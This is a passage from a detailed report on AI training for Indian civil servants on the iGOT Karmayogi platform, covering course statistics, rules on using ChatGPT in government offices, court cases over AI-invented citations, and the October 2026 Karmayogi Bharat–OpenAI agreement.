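Making courses compulsory gives officials more reason to click through them, since an official who only wants the entry in the APAR gains nothing from spending longer. The Comprehensive Assessment is the main safeguard. An official who skipped the lessons would struggle with its harder sections, at least on the first few attempts, which may help explain why so many more employees had finished their courses than the assessment. State employees are outside the appraisal rule and do not have to take the assessment.

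Employees' associations raised a different objection with The Secretariat. They accepted online courses but wanted the government to bring back classroom training, noting that ministries already have underused training centres. One union representative said it was better to hold such courses "in a practical form and not just online". *iGOT Karmayogi*, a July 2026 commentary by Aditi P, adds that officials in remote posts may lack the internet connection the platform requires. Both points matter for AI training, because a learner can memorise the definition of a language model from a video but needs time with a working tool to find out where it makes mistakes.

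### A much larger platform

The platform grew quickly under the new rule, though the rule was only part of the reason. Official figures for four dates show the change:

| Date | Registered users | Courses | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | 49 lakh | 1,500 | 1.9 crore |
| 10 December 2025 | 1.41 crore | 3,700 | 6 crore |
| 6 March 2026 | 1.51 crore | 4,400 | 7.7 crore |
| 5 August 2026 | 1.7 crore | 5,600 | 14.29 crore |

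The March figures come from an answer to parliament by the Department of Personnel & Training. The August figures come from Webindia123's *Over 1.7 crore users registered on iGOT Karmayogi platform* (2026), a news agency's account of another answer. It gives the number of certificates as "14.29" without a unit. The unit must be crore, because SuperKalam's *Parliament Question* (2026), a summary of an official release in late July, puts completions at 14.08 crore.

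Between March and August 2026 the total number of course completions nearly doubled, while the number of users rose by only about an eighth. Almost half of the new completions came from 2 to 10 April, when the government held a second national learning week, Sadhana Saptah. Employees completed 3.18 crore courses during the event, according to News On AIR's *SĀDHANA Saptah 2026 recorded over 3.18 crore course completions* (2026). That was about ten times the total for the learning week of October 2024.

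More than 46 lakh employees completed at least one course during the week, and they averaged about seven courses each. Employees of state and union territory governments made nearly 80% of the completions. DoPT's appraisal rule does not cover state employees, so it can't explain most of the surge. A campaign with a message from Prime Minister Modi, a four-hour target and digital badges probably explains more of it, perhaps helped by pressure from state governments.

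Teachers, police officers and other frontline staff completed 1.48 crore courses during the week, about 47% of the total, and many of them were taking structured training for the first time. The railway clerks and tax officials who dominated the 2024 week now share the platform with this much larger group, whose members may spend little of their working day at a computer.

Courses in Indian languages did not keep up with this growth. According to DoPT, about 1,280 of the 3,700 courses (35%) were in Hindi or a regional language in December 2025. By August 2026, 1,433 of 5,600 were (26%). AI-generated subtitles and transcripts in 11 languages make up for some of the shortfall, although an official who reads subtitles may still have to take a test in English.

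### From 105 AI courses to 218

AI training grew even faster than the rest. In March 2026 iGOT had 105 courses on AI and emerging technologies, according to DoPT's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Central Government Ministries/Departments* (2026). By July it had 218. The category includes cybersecurity and other subjects, and the government hasn't said how many of the courses are strictly about AI.

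The August answer, as reported by Webindia123, gives 7.3 crore enrolments in these courses and 3.35 crore completions. Deccan Chronicle had reported only the completions, rounded down to 3.3 crore, so the two reports don't conflict.

These courses make up about 4% of the catalogue but 23% of all completions. No AI course reached the top ten in the 2024 learning week. In the April 2026 learning week, about 36.6 lakh employees took at least one AI course.

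However, only 46% of enrolments in these courses had led to completion, compared with about 70% for the whole platform in December 2024. Many of the courses were new, so learners may still have been working through them, which could explain part of the difference. Campaigns may also have persuaded people to sign up for courses they had little intention of finishing.

Course completions are also almost the only result the government reports. In March 2026 a member of parliament, M.P. Abdussamad Samadani, asked whether the government had set timelines and measurable outcomes for bringing AI tools into decisions, public services and complaint handling. The government described the 105 courses and the data protection law in its answer but gave no timelines or outcomes.

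### What earns the "AI Daksh" badge

For the April learning week, the organisers recommended 16 AI courses and offered a badge called AI Daksh (*daksh* means skilled) to anyone who completed three of them. *AI Daksh Program* (2026) lists the courses with their providers and lengths. The Tea Board, a government body for the tea industry, circulated its own *Indicative List of AI courses* to staff, which includes 15 of the same courses and adds their levels. Together, the two lists are the clearest public record of AI training on iGOT before the October 2026 agreement.

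| Course | Provider | Length | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using responsible AI in administration (in Hindi) | Wadhwani Foundation | 44 min | Beginner |
| Core Areas of Artificial Intelligence | IIT Madras | 45 min | Beginner |
| Deep Tech and India | ORF, a think tank | 53 min | Intermediate |
| Fundamentals of Generative Artificial Intelligence | IIT Madras | 58 min | Beginner |
| Introduction to Artificial Intelligence | IIT Madras | 1 h 2 min | Beginner |
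| AI Applications in Government | National e-Governance Division | 1 h 8 min | Intermediate |
| AI ethics in good governance (in Hindi) | Wadhwani Foundation | 1 h 13 min | Beginner |
| AI in Government | Indian Institute of Science | 1 h 16 min | Beginner |
| Large Language Models | IIT Hyderabad | 1 h 31 min | Beginner |
| Artificial Intelligence for Karmayogis | Karmayogi Bharat and Fractal | 1 h 34 min | Beginner |
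| Basics of AI (in Hindi) | Microsoft | 1 h 34 min | Beginner |
| Artificial Intelligence in Finance | XLRI, a business school | 1 h 44 min | Beginner |
| Artificial Intelligence for Public Governance | Kyndryl and Data Security Council of India | 2 h 42 min | Intermediate |
| Governing with Artificial Intelligence | Kyndryl | 3 h 48 min | Not given |
| YUVA AI for All (in English and Hindi, listed separately) | IndiaAI Mission | 3 h 50 min | Beginner |

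An official could earn the badge with the three shortest courses, which take 44, 45 and 53 minutes, or 2 hours 22 minutes in all. The 44-minute course is in Hindi, so someone who needed English courses would have to replace it with the 58-minute course on generative AI, bringing the total to 2 hours 36 minutes. The three longest courses take more than ten hours and earn the same badge.

The fastest route to the badge includes a course on "deep tech" (businesses built on advanced science or engineering), which may have little to do with using AI in an office. The badge therefore shows that someone has had an introduction to the subject, but despite its name, it is much weaker evidence that they can use an AI tool well.

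Of the 15 courses for which the Tea Board gives a level, 12 are for beginners and three are intermediate. An introductory course from OpenAI would join similar ones from Indian universities, the IndiaAI Mission and companies including Microsoft. Judging by their titles, none of the courses is mainly about buying AI systems or negotiating with suppliers, and neither are any of OpenAI's own.

Officials who want more than an introduction can take longer courses from outside providers through iGOT's marketplace, such as a Vanderbilt University course of nearly nine hours on writing prompts. In January 2026 DoPT promoted a set of "specializations", including one in AI. These are sequences of courses that lead to a badge and extra Karma Points. DoPT's *New features introduced on the iGOT Karmayogi platform* (2026) describes them as "structured, role-aligned learning pathways". Karmayogi Bharat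 can also award a nationally recognised qualification in "AI led digital transformation".

Neither list includes OpenAI as a provider. This is only weak evidence that iGOT had no OpenAI lessons at the time, because the lists cover a small part of a catalogue that already had 105 AI and technology courses in March. But if OpenAI had delivered the lessons it promised in June 2025, the organisers of a national AI campaign would have had good reason to include them.

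### AI tools inside iGOT

The platform has 5,600 courses, so officials need help finding the right one. iGOT introduced two AI assistants during 2025, according to Millennium Post's *Over 4,155 e-learning courses in 23 languages with 28 states, UTs*. AI Sarthi (meaning charioteer, or guide) is a chatbot that suggests courses. AI Tutor answers questions within a course, explains difficult ideas and summarises the material.

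The Capacity Building Commission's *Mission Karmayogi showcases AI-Enabled Capacity Building of Civil Servants* (2026) describes these and several other tools. One of them, AI-CBP, helps ministries plan training by analysing official documents and the roles in a ministry, identifying the competencies each role needs, and listing courses to fill the gaps. This approach is closer to the Cabinet's original design than the general course lists of 2024 were.

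For example, a district officer who has just taken charge of medical supplies could ask AI Sarthi for help with purchasing rules, then ask AI Tutor to explain a clause in the course it suggested. Using a chatbot for a real task may teach the officer as much about AI as a video would. It is not public how many officials use the tools, how often the answers are wrong, or which company's AI models the tools run on.

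### The prime minister's remarks and Delhi's list

Modi praised the AI courses on 11 June 2026 at a meeting of the governing council of NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank. According to the minutes, he said the courses had become very popular and that officers needed continuous training because technology and administration had changed so much since they joined the government. The minutes also include a call for states to get more officers to take courses in AI and other new technologies.

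The message reached Delhi's departments only on 27 August, when Vikas Anand (2026), the Delhi government's director of training, passed it on to their heads and asked them to encourage staff to enrol. Anand attached an "indicative" list of ten courses and said that departments could choose others. OpenAI does not appear on this list either.

Delhi's list is more helpful than the one for the learning week because it includes a suggested audience for each course. Delhi recommends Artificial Intelligence for Karmayogis to everyone as the best starting point. The generative AI course is for under secretaries and others who use AI for drafting and analysis, and the longer course on public governance is for senior decision-makers.

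Nine of the ten courses also appear on the April list. The other, "AI Using Google Bard and ChatGPT for Beginners", is a 25-minute lesson from Invest India, the government's investment promotion agency. Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024, so the title was two and a half years out of date. The lesson is also too short for a ministry to prescribe under DoPT's appraisal guidelines.

Karmayogi Bharat is supposed to repeat its quality checks periodically, but an old lesson on Bard, a fast-changing chatbot, stayed in the catalogue long enough for a state-level training office to recommend it. OpenAI's product courses could go out of date just as quickly if nobody replaces them. Yet the Bard lesson is the only one on Delhi's list with a chatbot's name in its title, and Anand recommends it to beginners who want "practical exposure to AI tools".

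## Rules on using ChatGPT and other AI tools in Indian government offices, 2025 and 2026

Officials who have learned to use ChatGPT may not be allowed to use it at work. India's central government has neither publicly banned it across all ministries nor given general approval. What officials may do depends mainly on their ministry and the text they want to enter.

### The finance ministry's note

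The finance ministry issued the strictest known instruction in central government. On 29 January 2025 it sent all its departments a letter titled "Avoiding the Use of AI Tools/Apps in Office Devices", approved by the finance secretary, according to People Matters' *ChatGPT, DeepSeek banned as Finance Ministry tightens AI security policies*. The letter named ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, as examples of tools that put the confidentiality of government data and documents at risk. Rediff's *Finance ministry bans ChatGPT, DeepSeek on office devices over data risk* (2025) quotes the instruction that AI tools on office devices "may be strictly avoided". In Indian official letters "may be" is a polite way of giving an order, and most newspapers reported a ban. Three ministry officials confirmed that the letter was genuine, according to Dawn's *India’s finance ministry asks employees to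 avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*.

The published passages of the instruction make no exception for tools that the government supplies, so read literally, they could cover AI Sarthi, the chatbot inside iGOT. But they mention only office devices, so an employee who photographs a document and uploads it from a personal phone creates the same risk without clearly breaking the instruction.

A finance ministry employee taking an OpenAI Academy course could watch the videos on an office computer, but the note would bar them from doing the ChatGPT exercises there.

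A year later, however, staff under the same ministry had to study AI. The customs and service-tax appeals tribunal told all its employees to complete AI and cybersecurity training by 31 March 2026, according to JurisHour's *CESTAT Mandates AI, Cybersecurity Training for All Staff By 31 March 2026* (2026). Taxscan's *CESTAT directs officials to complete AI, cyber security courses by March* reported that the requirement also covered the two central tax boards and that employees could take the courses on iGOT.

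There appears to be no public report that the ministry has withdrawn the note, and no recent confirmation that it still enforces it. Eight weeks after the note, the minister of state for personnel, Jitendra Singh, told parliament there was "no specific prohibition" on AI tools in any government department. His statement is hard to reconcile with the note unless he meant that no rule applied across the whole government. He also said his ministry kept no data on officials' use of AI applications, according to ThePrint's *No specific prohibition on use of AI-based tools by govt depts*.

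### Guidance for everyone else

In November 2024 three members of parliament asked the IT ministry (MeitY) whether any order allowed officials to use foreign tools such as WhatsApp, Google Docs and ChatGPT for official work. MeitY's reply, *Use of Applications and AI Tools for Official Purposes* (2024), referred them to the government's Manual of Office Procedure, which covers the handling of confidential files, and to the IndiaAI Mission's work on trustworthy AI. It did not identify an order allowing or forbidding ChatGPT.

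In his March 2025 answer, Singh said that general security rules apply instead. The most relevant come from the National Informatics Centre (NIC), which runs much of the government's computing. Its *Cyber Security Do's & Don'ts* forbids employees to upload or save "internal/restricted/confidential government data or files" on non-government services. The rule is best known for ruling out storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, but it also seems to cover pasting a file into ChatGPT, since that puts a copy on a private company's computers.

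The word "internal" covers much more than secrets, including documents that may be harmless, such as a draft agenda for a staff meeting.

NIC's rules on data apply to temporary, contract and outsourced workers as well as permanent employees, whereas the appraisal rule on training mostly doesn't cover contract staff. Business Standard reported that department heads and their information security officers may act against anyone who breaks NIC's rules.

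In March 2025, CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, advised people not to use online generative AI tools "for professional work involving sensitive information", according to The Navhind Times. ThePrint's *Not all AI apps are safe; tech prone to attacks* reported that CERT-In also suggested signing up with an anonymous account not linked to the user's personal or professional identity. That advice could be hard to follow in official training if iGOT had to match ChatGPT accounts to officials' records.

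The advisory was for the general public, but MeitY's handbook for officials, *Cyber Hygiene for Government Employees* (2025), says that CERT-In's guidelines and advisories "must be followed". The handbook lists citizens' identity numbers, health records and tax information among the data officials have to protect.

On 25 May 2026 CERT-In published more detailed advice for organisations in general. CERT-In (2026) recommends that they restrict uploads of sensitive information to public AI services, write an acceptable-use policy, look for AI tools that staff use without permission, and have a person check what the AI produces. A ministry that followed this advice would give its staff a list of permitted tools and tasks. Few such lists, if any, are public.

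MeitY also published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, but these set out principles for the whole economy. India still had no separate AI law in 2026, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026).

States can add their own rules. In September 2026 the head of the Madhya Pradesh police issued 24 guidelines, mostly about social media. They also forbid officers to share sensitive or confidential documents with AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Choudhury (2026) reported in *MP Cops Barred From Making Reels In Uniform* that the police leadership had noticed growing use of AI in the force. As reported, the guidelines do not stop officers from using a chatbot for other work.

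Many central officials were using ChatGPT anyway. In February 2026 the Cabinet Secretary, T. V. Somanathan, asked every ministry to describe its use of AI and plan further uses. ThePrint's *Ministries get marching orders to ready roadmap* (2026) found that several ministries already used ChatGPT and similar tools to draft internal notes, prepare presentations and summarise research. One senior official said the request had made departments formalise use that was previously "informal or ad hoc". NIC's rule appears to bar officials from drafting internal notes with a public chatbot unless they give it only general instructions.

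A false report that July added to the confusion by claiming that MeitY had told ministries not to deploy OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity models. Webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026) reported that the government's fact-checkers had dismissed it as fake. Their denial was about cybersecurity models, so it did not permit the use of ChatGPT for office work.

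### What happens to text typed into a chatbot

When an official pastes a letter into ChatGPT, the text goes to computers that OpenAI owns or rents, where the model processes it and sends back a reply. OpenAI normally stores the conversation so that the user can return to it later. The government has no control over that copy, which a hacker might steal or a foreign court might demand.

OpenAI may also use conversations on a personal account to train later models unless the user turns this off. CERT-In gave this as a reason not to share sensitive information. A model can sometimes repeat fragments of its training text, even though it doesn't store that text as a searchable file. A user can't easily have the text removed once training has finished.

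Questions to a chatbot can reveal sensitive information even when they contain no documents. Bordoloi (2025), in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?*, imagines a senior defence official who repeatedly asks a chatbot about the range and capabilities of hypersonic missiles. Each question might be suitable for a public search engine, but together they could suggest what the ministry is planning, and removing names from documents does not prevent this.

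A business account reduces some of these risks. OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default, and an employer can manage its employees' accounts and agree with OpenAI on how long it keeps the data. Since 2025, OpenAI has also offered some business customers storage in India. Indian authorities can more easily enforce their rules on data kept in the country, but an American court could still order OpenAI, as an American company, to hand over data it controls there. Storing text in India also does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models process it there.

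ChatGPT is still not a government service. A ministry that wanted its staff to use a business account for internal files would still need to authorise it and reconcile that with NIC's rule. Rediff describes the October 2026 agreement as training through iGOT, so the lessons may not come with a ChatGPT account of any kind.

### The data protection law and the answer of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, in the same question that asked for timelines and outcomes, M.P. Abdussamad Samadani asked how the government would ensure that officials used AI ethically and protected personal data. Singh answered by citing the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and the rules made under it in 2025. According to GConnect's *Government Prioritising AI Upskilling of Employees Through iGOT Karmayogi Platform*, he listed four requirements:

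- An organisation may process personal data only for a lawful purpose.
- It needs the person's free, specific and informed consent.
- It must protect the data with safeguards such as encryption or masking, which hides part of a record.
- Organisations that the government designates as "significant", for example because they hold a great deal of data, must appoint an independent auditor.

The Act is less strict for public bodies than this list suggests. It lets the state process personal data without fresh consent for some purposes, such as providing certain benefits and services. The central government can also exempt particular agencies on grounds such as national security. The original timetable gave organisations until May 2027 to meet most of their duties, so Singh was largely describing future obligations.

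A ministry without an exemption will still have to keep citizens' data secure, even if it did not need their consent to collect it. If an employee pasted a citizen's file into a personal chatbot account, the ministry would struggle to show that it had kept the data secure.

The reply also covered only part of what Samadani had asked. A data protection law doesn't stop an official from relying on a wrong or biased AI answer, and it doesn't protect a confidential budget paper that contains no personal data. GConnect's account of the reply includes nothing on checking AI output or telling citizens when an official has used AI.

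### Summarising a citizen's complaint

A woman might write to a central ministry because her cooking-gas subsidy has stopped, and include her address, bank details and Aadhaar number, the 12-digit number that identifies residents of India. The official who has to summarise her letter for a superior and draft a reply might want to use ChatGPT.

No published rule deals with this case, so the table applies the general ones.

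| Step | Finance ministry, on an office device | Ministry with no ban of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the whole letter into a personal ChatGPT account | No | No |
| Remove the name and numbers, then paste the rest | No | Doubtful |
| Ask for a general template for replying to someone whose subsidy has stopped | No | Probably, if local instructions allow it |
| Complete and check the reply in the government's own system | Yes | Yes |

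The second step is doubtful because the letter may still count as internal once it is on a government file. The remaining details could also identify the woman. If she mentions a small village, a rare illness and a date, her neighbours would know who she is.

The third step avoids both problems because nothing from the letter goes into ChatGPT. The official might ask for a polite reply under 150 words that explains the delay, says what the citizen should do next and gives a contact. The official then adds the facts and checks any rule or deadline in the draft against an official source.

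ChatGPT has helped with the reply, but the official still has to read and summarise the letter unaided, which is not what they originally wanted. Officials taking OpenAI's introductory course could practise safely on an invented letter, but they would need an approved tool to use the same method on real ones.

### Assistants that governments supply

In August 2026 Maharashtra approved an AI assistant called Indus, made by the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, for about 2,500 officials. They can use it to draft notes and replies, research policies, summarise and translate documents, analyse data and make scanned records searchable, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work*. It works in 22 languages, including Marathi, the state's main language.

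Sarvam says that Indus runs entirely on audited computers in India and that the state can inspect the systems. An official there could probably give Indus the whole complaint about the gas subsidy, because answering citizens is one of its intended uses. The state would still need rules on who can see the conversations and how long Sarvam keeps them, and the official would have to check the summary. The 2,500 users are a tiny part of the state's workforce of hundreds of thousands.

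Central bodies have introduced AI tools with narrower uses than ChatGPT. In September 2026 the government's language-technology programme, BHASHINI, launched a translation tool for the national auditor's official documents and reports. In its statement, the government promised controlled access and human oversight, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026). Such a tool avoids much of the uncertainty over ChatGPT because the auditor's office has approved it for a specific job.

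Government offices may start using more AI tools. In July 2026 MeitY's National e-Governance Division approved six companies, including Tata Consultancy Services and CoRover, to supply AI services to central departments, states and public companies. Departments can hire them directly for two years, with a possible third, which should speed up purchasing, according to ANI's *MeitY Empowers 6 Firms for Government AI Mission* (2026). The six include Kyndryl, which already provides courses on iGOT, but not OpenAI.

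The central government does not appear to have announced a general AI assistant for all its employees. Until it does, most people who take an AI course on iGOT will have no approved tool for confidential work afterwards.

### Orders that cited invented judgments

Keeping documents out of chatbots does not prevent errors in the chatbots' answers. The best-documented errors by Indian officials when using chatbots involve court judgments. Tax and customs officers decide disputes much as judges do and cite earlier judgments to justify their orders. A chatbot asked for a supporting case may invent one with a convincing name and reference, an error called a hallucination.

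In October 2025 the Bombay High Court cancelled an income-tax assessment of the company KMG Wires. The company had declared an income of Rs 3.09 crore (about 31 million rupees), but the tax department assessed it at Rs 27.91 crore. Most of the difference came from loans by directors, and the assessing officer had justified the method of calculation by citing three decisions that did not exist. The officer had also overlooked a supplier's reply of about 100 pages. The judges told the department to explain where the decisions came from and warned officials not to rely blindly on AI results. However, the court's order, reproduced in Taxheal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025), does not establish that the officer had used AI.

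A larger case, *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India* (2026), reached the Supreme Court in 2026. A customs officer in Surat had imposed a penalty of Rs 425.28 crore (about 4.25 billion rupees) on a man accused of declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown ones. The judges checked the officer's citations themselves and found that some of the cases did not exist or had false references, and that some real ones did not support the officer's points. On 2 September they cancelled the penalty and sent the case to another officer, without deciding whether the man had misdeclared the diamonds. The Gujarat High Court had reviewed the order containing these citations and upheld the penalty in January.

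Both officers worked under the finance ministry. The tax assessment came two months after the ministry's note on AI tools, and the customs order came eight months after it. If the officers used AI on office computers, they ignored the note. If they used their own phones or computers, the note didn't clearly apply.

A state tax officer in Gujarat did admit to using AI. Devang Arvindkumar Yadav, who was still on probation, cancelled Faiz Enterprise's registration for the goods and services tax in December 2025. The tax authorities rejected the firm's request to restore the registration and then its appeal, according to Taxo.online's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026). The firm showed that one of the judgments cited in Yadav's order appeared not to exist and that two others did not support the order. Yadav apologised to the Gujarat High Court,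 blamed inexperience and said he had since attended training on using AI to draft orders.

Inexperience can't explain every case. Earlier in 2026, the same court found that a tax commissioner, a much more senior official, seemed to have relied on AI-generated citations without reading the judgments, TaxGuru reported. A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh also cited four invented judgments and told the High Court they had never used an AI tool for an order before, according to ApniLaw's *Supreme Court calls trial courts reliance on AI generated fake judgments misconduct*.

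These cases can't show how often officials make such errors. They were discovered because someone with a lot at stake checked the citations. A person refused a small benefit may not have the time or money to do that.

The courts have responded by making officials responsible for whatever they sign. In July 2026, in a case about a company-law tribunal, the Supreme Court ruled that an order relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the false material made no difference to the result. The judges added that they were not restricting the proper use of AI.

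Gujarat's tax department has the most practical instructions. It issued them on 18 August 2026, five days after the High Court first criticised Yadav's order. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) describes what officers must do when an AI tool suggests a judgment:

1. Find the judgment in an official source.
2. If the tool has paraphrased it, find the original paragraph and quote that instead.
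3. Check that later rulings have not overturned it.
4. Apply it to the facts in their own reasoning.

The court said it would treat any breach as contempt. An AI course could teach these steps in an hour using a real order and a few false citations, which would probably help a tax officer more than another lesson on writing prompts.

The Supreme Court also published draft rules for courts and tribunals, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*, for comment in June, and had not finalised them by early September. The draft would bar officers from using an AI hallucination as an excuse for a wrong decision. They would have to take reasonable care to verify AI output unless they recorded their reasons for not doing so, an exception that fits poorly with the July ruling.

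The draft also offers limited help with cases like the diamond penalty. Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* (2026) points out that the draft sets up committees to supervise AI in courts and tribunals but names no equivalent for officers who decide cases inside government departments. Gujarat has written a procedure for its tax officers. Central customs officers have to meet the same standard, but their department does not appear to have published a procedure for them.

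## The October 2026 agreement: what was promised and what was not said

The October 2026 agreement covers training, and nothing published about it changes the rules on which AI tools officials may use. Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI announced it on 21 October and made one concrete promise, that resources from OpenAI Academy would become available through iGOT. According to the announcement as published by Odisha Diary, this will support "continuous learning and professional development across government".

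The promise of "resources" is broad enough to cover both a set of links to ten-minute videos and fourteen courses rebuilt for Indian officials.

The parties' stated aim is more ambitious. They want government personnel to use AI confidently and responsibly and to turn new skills into "better public outcomes", according to a Press Trust of India report carried by Rediff. Confidence is the easiest of these for a short course to deliver. Responsible use depends partly on rules that neither party makes. Neither appears to have explained what responsible use would mean for, say, an official in the finance ministry, which told its staff in 2025 to keep ChatGPT off office devices.

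In support of the agreement, Chhavi Bhardwaj, the chief executive of Karmayogi Bharat, stressed the need for practical AI skills "to reshape governance", in Rediff's paraphrase. Pragya Misra of OpenAI India pointed to the platform's potential "to build practical AI capability at scale" for 1.7 crore (17 million) government employees. That figure is the number of iGOT accounts, not a target for the new lessons. Their emphasis on practical skills suggests that officials should get to try AI tools as well as watch videos about them.

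The public record doesn't show who signed the agreement or whether they signed it on the day it was announced. Official notices of such agreements often include these details. For example, when the state of Himachal Pradesh joined Mission Karmayogi's training arrangements, the Capacity Building Commission published the names of the signatories, including Bhardwaj, and the occasion of the signing.

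### Compared with the June 2025 agreement

OpenAI had already promised lessons for iGOT in its June 2025 agreement with the IndiaAI Mission. The October 2026 agreement with Karmayogi Bharat repeats that promise but, as far as the public record shows, omits most of the 2025 agreement's other commitments.

| | June 2025 agreement | October 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Indian party | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Karmayogi Bharat, under DoPT |
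| Where the lessons go | OpenAI Academy, the FutureSkills portal and iGOT | iGOT |
| Audience | Students, developers, teachers, civil servants, non-profit leaders and small-business owners | Central and state government employees |
| Languages for officials | English, Hindi and four others | Not public |
| Other commitments | Workshops, hackathons, API credits and help with training teachers | None public |

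The list of audiences for June 2025 combines accounts from Daily Excelsior and News Arena India. Reports differ slightly on the languages. Sadashiv (2025), in the newspaper Mint, described public-sector training in all six languages, while other reports said English and Hindi would come first. Either way, the earlier announcement gave officials more information about languages than the later one appears to.

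The most important change is the partner, because Karmayogi Bharat can itself add lessons to iGOT's catalogue. The audience is also narrower and more clearly defined, and explicitly includes state employees.

Neither party appears to have explained publicly why OpenAI needed a second agreement. The main reason is probably that the first was with a different partner. Karmayogi Bharat signs agreements directly with course suppliers. On 30 July 2025, eight weeks after OpenAI's first agreement, it signed one with the DPI Academy, a joint project of two Indian organisations that teaches officials about digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). The first course went live on iGOT straight after the signing, according to Artha Global (2025), one of the two organisations. If Karmayogi Bharat expects such an agreement from every outside supplier, OpenAI still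 needed one after June 2025.

Changes at both organisations may also have played a part. OpenAI had much less training to offer in June 2025. Karmayogi Bharat had a different chief executive, V. Lalithalakshmi, when it signed with the DPI Academy, so Bhardwaj may have reopened an arrangement that had stalled. Alternatively, the first agreement may have expired, but its duration isn't public either.

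### Twelve things a reader would want to know

The terms that would show how much the agreement matters do not appear to be public, but most can be at least partly inferred from existing rules or earlier practice.

| Question | Nearest available evidence |
|---|---|
| What does the full text say? | Only the announcement and news reports based on it |
| How long does it last? | None |
| Does anyone pay? | The Academy's courses are free |
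| Is it exclusive? | iGOT already has AI courses from Microsoft, Kyndryl and Indian universities |
| How many courses will there be? | The Academy has fourteen |
| In which languages? | The June 2025 agreement promised six |
| When do they start? | The announcement uses the future tense and gives no known date |
| Who checks the content? | Karmayogi Bharat must have iGOT courses validated |
| Do they count towards the APAR? | Only if a ministry or DoPT prescribes them |
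| Who holds learners' data? | Karmayogi Bharat controls the data that iGOT collects |
| Do learners get ChatGPT accounts? | The announcement is about training material |
| How will the parties measure results? | iGOT usually reports enrolments and completions |

OpenAI probably charges nothing for the lessons. When it expanded the Academy on 21 September 2026, a month before the announcement, all the courses were free to anyone with a ChatGPT account (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths*). Indian officials could therefore have taken them without any agreement. iGOT can add a place in the catalogue officials already use, a record of completion and, if a ministry wants it, credit in their appraisals.

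The lessons are free, but a course written for American office workers needs translation, Indian examples and regular updates, and it isn't public whether OpenAI or Karmayogi Bharat will pay for that work. A free supply also tends to leave fewer public records than a purchase. Tender documents would normally have shown what Karmayogi Bharat asked for and how long the contract would run.

The agreement almost certainly doesn't give every iGOT user a paid ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, published in September 2026, offers American public bodies half-price usage and accounts without the usual licence fee of US$15 per user per month. At that price, accounts for iGOT's 17 million users would be worth about US$255 million a month. If OpenAI had offered India anything on that scale, both parties would have had strong reason to announce it.

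A smaller offer is possible, such as accounts for one ministry or for the length of a course. OpenAI's work with the state of Odisha is an example of a broader arrangement. OpenAI planned separate sessions there for senior and mid-level officials, including advice on when to be cautious with AI tools. It also offered API credits to the state's IT department, according to Convergence Now's *Odisha Brings OpenAI into Colleges and State Departments for AI Training*. One project under consideration was an assistant for officials built on ChatGPT, which might eventually give them an approved tool for practising what they learned. Nothing published about the October agreement promises iGOT's users such a tool.

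Karmayogi Bharat's founding memorandum requires it to have courses validated and to follow the CBC's guidelines, and no published exception covers OpenAI. Reviewers would need to check that the lessons suit government work as well as that they are accurate. For example, a lesson might tell learners to upload a spreadsheet from work and ask ChatGPT to find trends in it. That is reasonable advice for a shop owner, but an official who followed it with an internal file could break the government's security rules. A reviewer could replace the exercise with one that uses invented figures. It isn't public whether Karmayogi Bharat may edit OpenAI's material in this way or has to accept it as supplied.

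The same question will come up whenever ChatGPT changes. If iGOT hosts its own copy of a lesson, that copy could fall out of date when OpenAI updates the lesson on its site. If iGOT only links to OpenAI's version, the lesson stays current, but OpenAI could change it after the reviewers have approved it.

An OpenAI course counts towards an official's annual appraisal (APAR) only if a ministry or DoPT prescribes it, so Karmayogi Bharat can't decide this by itself. No public order appears to name an OpenAI course. Unless one does, a central official who has to finish prescribed courses by 31 March 2027 has little career reason to take OpenAI's lessons first.

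What data OpenAI gets about learners depends on where the lesson runs. If a tax inspector watches a video inside iGOT, Karmayogi Bharat records that she finished it, and OpenAI need not know who she is. If iGOT sends her to the Academy's site, she has to sign in with a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI can link the course to that account.

Exercises in ChatGPT also record what a learner typed, as well as whether she passed. Even totals without names could be useful to OpenAI, since they would show which departments were most interested in its products. The parties could limit this by keeping the lessons inside iGOT, or by agreeing that OpenAI will use the data only to run the course. Whether they have agreed to either is not public.

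The parties are likely to report progress in enrolments and completions, as happened under an earlier agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft supplied iGOT with modules on cybersecurity, project management and AI, and on its own products, including Excel, PowerPoint and the data-analysis program Power BI. In the first year, officials enrolled 3.1 lakh (310,000) times and completed courses 2.14 lakh (214,000) times, according to the Capacity Building Commission. That is a completion rate of about 69%, close to the rate for the whole platform at the end of 2024.

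OpenAI could well exceed those totals. A single learning week on iGOT in April 2026 produced more than 3 crore (30 million) completions, and if OpenAI's lessons are on the recommended list for the next one, they could reach a large audience within days. But completions would not show whether the public got better service. To test that, a pensions department, for example, would need to record how long replies took and how many contained mistakes, before and after its staff took the course. No plan to do this kind of testing appears to be public.

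Indian citizens can request the missing terms under the Right to Information Act of 2005, which covers bodies that the government owns and should therefore include Karmayogi Bharat. The Act normally requires an answer within 30 days. Karmayogi Bharat could withhold trade secrets or other commercially confidential material unless the public interest in releasing it was greater. That exemption might cover a price, but it would be harder to justify for the list of languages or the start date. Members of parliament could also ask DoPT, whose written answers are the source of many of the published figures on iGOT.

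### What an MoU binds the parties to

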